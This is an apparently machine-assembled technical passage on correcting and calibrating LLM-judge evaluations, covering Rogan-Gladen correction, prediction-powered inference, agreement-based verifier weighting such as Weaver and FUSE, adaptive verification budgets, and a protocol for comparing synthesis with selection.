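Rogan and Gladen published this correction for medical screening tests in 1978, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to LLM judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They show that uncorrected scores can be too high or too low. A judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones overstates accuracy when the true value is below 75% and understates it when the true value is above 75%.

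Judges can make different errors on different kinds of text. For instance, a synthesiser might remove a contradiction that would have alerted the judge to a mistake. In the following invented example, the judge accepts wrong synthesised answers twice as often as wrong selected ones.

| | Synthesis | Selection |
|---|---|---|
| Observed rate | 60% | 58% |
| True-positive rate | 85% | 85% |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 10% |
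| Corrected rate | (0.60 − 0.20) / 0.65 = 61.5% | (0.58 − 0.10) / 0.75 = 64% |

Synthesis leads by two points before the correction and trails by 2.5 after it. Correcting both methods with a single average false-positive rate of 15% would instead give 64.3% for synthesis and 61.4% for selection, widening the false lead to 2.9 points. Researchers therefore need to calibrate the judge separately on synthesised and selected answers.

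This kind of reversal has occurred with real data. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions with a known answer key. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind, and a correction that used the same error rates for both models put it 33 points behind. Both 95% intervals excluded the true difference. The judge was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers. The gap between its true-positive and false-positive rates was 9 points for Gemma and 38 for Qwen. The correction divides by that gap, so a small gap magnifies every error.

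Separate calibration removed the false certainty but left an interval from −64 to +53 points, because no formula can recover the answer from the verdicts of a judge that can barely tell right answers from wrong ones.

Calibrating even a decent judge takes many expert labels. In the invented example, suppose experts label 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers from each method to measure the judge's error rates. If the two calibrations are independent, the 95% interval for the difference between the methods is about ±10 points, however many more answers the judge scores. If the experts instead graded both methods' answers to 200 random questions, and the methods differed in correctness on 15% of them, comparing those grades directly would give an interval of about ±5 points without using the judge.

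Lee, Zeng and colleagues describe a case in which about 200 labels give an interval less than 10 points wide, but the corrected accuracy there is zero, so the interval can extend only upward. They suggest starting with ten correct and ten incorrect answers, then labelling more of whichever kind adds more uncertainty.

The correction also assumes that the error rates are the same for all the answers. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of points from reviews of scientific papers were similar. On 164 pairs that people had labelled, the model recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers used those rates to correct the model's results on 65,704 pairs, and list the assumption of constant error rates as a limitation.

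### What Kim's audit could and could not settle

Kim compared a synthesiser with and without candidates, scoring answers by matching their text to the key and then using an LLM judge. To check the judge, Kim took 60 judged responses, 12 from each of five groups of experiments. Two people graded them without seeing the judge's verdicts, then resolved their eight disagreements.

The judge agreed with the final human grade on 50 of the 60, or 83.3%. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.645. All ten errors went the same way:

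| | People marked it correct | People marked it incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Judge marked it correct | 16 | 0 |
| Judge marked it incorrect | 10 | 34 |

The judge rejected ten correct answers, all on FRAMES, because they used a paraphrase, another name or a different unit. The audit found no false positives among the 34 incorrect answers, but with so few, the true false-positive rate could still be about 8%.

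The audit could not determine whether the judge was equally strict in every condition. It had only twelve responses per group, and its sample was not designed to compare the conditions that Kim's main results depend on. With the stronger group of candidates, for example, repeating one answer in every slot scored 58.7% and showing it once scored 55.3%. If the scoring accepted 90% of correct answers in the first condition and 84% in the second, and no wrong answers in either, the true rates would be 65.2% and 65.8%, and repetition would show no gain. About 490 correct answers per condition would be needed to reliably detect a six-point difference in strictness. Kim acknowledges this gap and leaves the main results uncorrected.

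### Combining a few trusted labels with many judged answers

Prediction-powered inference uses expert grades as the main estimate and the judge's verdicts to refine it. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes it as a way to gain precision by combining a small labelled sample with predictions on a large unlabelled one. For a share of correct answers, the estimate is

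$$\hat\theta = \bar Y + \lambda(\hat p_{\text{all}} - \hat p_{\text{labelled}}),$$

where $\bar Y$ is the share that experts mark correct in the labelled sample, $\hat p_{\text{labelled}}$ is the share that the judge accepts in the same sample, and $\hat p_{\text{all}}$ is the share that it accepts in the large sample. The weight $\lambda$ determines how much the judge's verdicts count.

Suppose experts mark 62% of 200 answers correct. The judge accepts 66% of those answers but only 64% of 5,000 others. The labelled answers were apparently a little better than average, so with $\lambda = 1$ the estimate falls by the same 2 points, from 62% to 60%. A judge that is equally lenient on both sets doesn't bias the estimate, because its leniency cancels when one acceptance rate is subtracted from the other.

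A refined version called PPI++ chooses $\lambda$ to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the judge is useless, $\lambda$ falls towards zero and the estimate uses only the expert labels. With a very large judged sample, the judge reduces the variance by a fraction equal to the square of the correlation between its verdicts and the truth. For the synthesised answers in the invented example, 200 labels would then give the same precision as about 340 labels without a judge. The benefit is smaller with a weak judge. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) found that GPT-5.2's verdicts matched people's on 68.34% of about 55,000 comparisons between chatbots. If its errors were symmetrical and both sides won equally often, 200 human labels would give the precision of only about 230.

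Prediction-powered inference needs labelled answers that represent the rest, while the older formula needs constant error rates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues show that when the labelled answers come from a different mix of tasks, the older formula can stay accurate but prediction-powered inference cannot. However, researchers who can label a random sample of the target tasks meet the requirement for prediction-powered inference by design, whereas constant error rates are hard to guarantee. To compare synthesis with selection, they can apply prediction-powered inference to the difference in scores on each question.

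In Fiedler's biology case, PPI++ was the only method that clearly identified the right winner, but it overestimated Gemma's lead. It estimated 14.9 points, with an interval from 5.9 to 23.7, when the true lead was 4.8. On mathematics questions, where the judges were better and the models almost tied, its intervals contained the true difference.

### Estimating verifiers' accuracy from their agreement

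Several judges who agree often are probably accurate, provided that they don't share the same faults. Suppose three judges each make errors at the same rate on right and wrong answers. If judges i and j have accuracies $a_i$ and $a_j$ and err independently, their rate of agreement $g_{ij}$ satisfies

$$2g_{ij}-1 = (2a_i-1)(2a_j-1).$$

If A and B agree on 74% of answers, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%, the left-hand sides are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Then $(2a_A-1)^2 = 0.48 \times 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64$, so A is 90% accurate. The same method, which needs no graded answers, gives 80% for B and 70% for C.

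Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, build on this idea in a system called Weaver. It combines up to 33 reward models and LLM judges in four steps:

1. It converts their scores into accept or reject votes and discards the least useful verifiers.
2. It uses labels for about 1% of the data to estimate what share of candidates is correct.
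3. It finds the accuracies that best explain how often each pair of verifiers votes the same way.
4. It gives more weight to the more accurate verifiers and returns the candidate most likely to be correct.

In *FUSE*, Lee, Ma and colleagues (2026) use no labels. Their method requires that more than half of the verifiers be better than chance and that any three err independently once the answer's correctness is fixed. They do not expect real verifiers to meet the second condition, so they derived a partial test of it. Under independence, the ratio between the covariance of three verifiers' votes and the covariance of two of them depends only on the third verifier. If the ratio changes with the choice of the other two, the condition fails. FUSE adjusts each verifier's threshold for accepting an answer to make the ratios as stable as possible before estimating accuracy. An earlier method without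 this adjustment did worse than a plain average of the verifiers in seven of ten settings.

The table shows how often each method selected a correct candidate in Lee, Ma and colleagues' tests. Weaver had labels for 5% of the questions.

| Test | Random candidate | Plain average | Weaver | FUSE | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, Llama 3.3 70B | 42.3% | 57.6% | 64.1% | 64.4% | 75.3% |
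| GPQA Diamond, Llama 3.1 8B | 28.3% | 38.4% | 46.5% | 42.7% | 95.0% |
| Mathematical Olympiad problems | 53.3% | 63.8% | 62.1% | 63.8% | not reported |
| Humanity's Last Exam, solvable questions | 52.1% | 51.4% | 51.2% | 54.3% | 100% |

FUSE and Weaver both work well when the verifiers are informative. On the hardest test, FUSE did only two points better than random choice, and Weaver did slightly worse than random choice. Researchers most need these methods for tasks without a verifier, but such tasks are often hard in the same way, so the methods may help least there.

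Shared errors make the estimates too optimistic. Under the common-shock model with a correlation of 0.5, if three judges are each 70% accurate, each pair would agree on 79% of answers, and the formula would put each judge's accuracy at 88%. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) gave three LLM judges the 12 most confident errors of a specialised judging model on each of several datasets. On all but one dataset, the LLM judges repeated the wrong verdict in 30 to 36 of their 36 judgements, when a baseline predicted 14 to 20. Some of those "errors" may be faults in the human labels, but the judges were clearly not independent.

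The same assumption underlies the main version of a method by Ai and colleagues, which estimates models' accuracies from their agreement and weights their votes accordingly. They extend their theory to dependent models, but agreement alone still can't reveal a fault that every model shares. If all the judges prefer synthesised prose, Weaver or FUSE would treat their agreement as accuracy. FUSE's stability test might not detect the problem either, since passing it does not prove independence. Both systems have mainly been used to choose among sampled candidates. Anyone using them to compare synthesis with selection first needs to check their estimates against expert labels for each of those two methods.

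### Paying for a limited number of checks

Sometimes a reliable check exists but is slow, such as an expert review or a long test. You can then use a faster judge to choose which answers to check. Suppose a candidate takes 1 minute to write and score, and a reliable check takes 10. Half the candidates get high scores and are right 40% of the time, while the rest are right 2% of the time. Including writing and scoring, each verified correct answer takes about 52 minutes if you check every candidate, but 30 if you check only the high scorers.

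Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci (2026) prove in *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* that a threshold of this kind is the best policy when the probabilities are known. Their algorithm, ADAP, handles the usual case, where the probabilities are unknown. It generates a small batch of candidates and checks the highest-scoring ones. If none passes, it generates a larger batch, adds it to the unchecked candidates and allows more checks. Harder questions therefore get more candidates and more checks.

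On competition mathematics and programming problems with at least one correct candidate, ADAP always found a correct answer. The cheapest fixed plan that also did so cost 2.9 times as much on mathematics and 5.5 times as much on programming. The proven guarantee is much looser, at up to 154 times the best possible cost, and it holds only if a higher score never means a lower chance of being right.

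When such checks are available, a system can combine synthesis and selection by adding the synthesised answer to the candidates and returning whichever passes. But if the scorer overrates synthesised text, the combined ranking may violate ADAP's assumption, and the system may waste checks on wrong answers with high scores.

A cheap judge alone can't replace the checks on hard questions. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) shows that extra candidates eventually stop helping when the verifier accepts some wrong answers. If 5% of candidates are right, and the judge accepts 85% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, only about 31% of the answers it accepts are right, however many candidates there are.

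One partial check can help score several candidates if they make the same claim. *Best-of-Evidence* (2026) checks individual claims in answers to questions about medical images and reuses each result for every candidate it affects. A synthesiser could use the same results, although the paper studies only selection.

Checking only the doubtful answers would save money but hide a judge's most confident errors, which may include its errors on polished synthesised text. *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (Hajihashemi and Shen, 2026) describes a system that accepts answers with high scores, rejects those with low scores and pays to verify the rest. The system also checks a small random share of the answers it has accepted or rejected. An answer that had a one in 20 chance of being checked counts 20 times when the system updates its thresholds, so the checked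 answers represent the unchecked ones. Researchers can use the same weighting to estimate a method's accuracy from such checks.

### A protocol for comparing synthesis with selection

A study that follows these steps could support a claim about tasks that have no verifier.

1. Choose two sets of tasks. The proxy set has reliable answers and resembles the target set in subject, difficulty and length of answer. The target set contains the tasks that matter.
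2. Generate the same number of candidates for every question, and run every method on them:
   - selection by the same model that does the synthesis, with the same material in its prompt
   - synthesis
   - a rewrite of the selected answer without the other candidates
   - a fresh-solve arm
   - majority vote, where answers are short enough to match.
3. Have someone outside the team hold the proxy answers and the expert grades. Before opening them, the team fixes its prompts, judge, length limits, rules for excluding answers and main comparison. Any labels it uses to improve the judge must come from a separate set.
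4. Hide the method from both the judge and the experts. Remove any mention of the candidates, show pairs in both orders, and use a judge unrelated to the models under test.
5. Draw a random sample of target questions and have experts grade every candidate as well as the new answers. The candidates' grades also supply the scores for selection and the oracle.
6. Estimate the difference with prediction-powered inference, and compare it with the result from the expert grades alone.

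The size of the expert sample depends on how often one method is correct and the other is not. The table gives the number of questions needed for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, without help from a judge.

| Real difference | Methods differ on 15% of questions | Methods differ on 30% of questions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 110 | 230 |
| 5 points | 460 | 930 |
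| 2.5 points | 1,880 | 3,760 |

Grading four candidates, a synthesised answer, a rewrite and a fresh solve for each of 460 questions would take 3,220 expert grades. A good judge can reduce that number, and a small pilot would show by how much. For graded scores, the number of questions needed depends on how much the score difference varies between questions. If its standard deviation is 20 points, detecting an average difference of three points takes about 350 questions. The oracle also needs two sets of grades, one to choose the best candidate and another to score it.

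The published results should include enough detail for readers to see where a lead came from:

- the judge's raw scores and the corrected scores for each method, with intervals
- the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates for each method, also with intervals
- the difference between the judged lead and the real lead on the proxy tasks
- the share of all-wrong sets, the recovery rate and the retention rate
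- the length of the answers and the total cost of each method, including failed or unfinished runs.

Fiedler recommends weaker claims when a judge is poor at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, or is better at it for some of the methods being compared than for others. If the raw and corrected scores favour different methods, the headline result should be the corrected difference with its interval, even when that interval includes zero.
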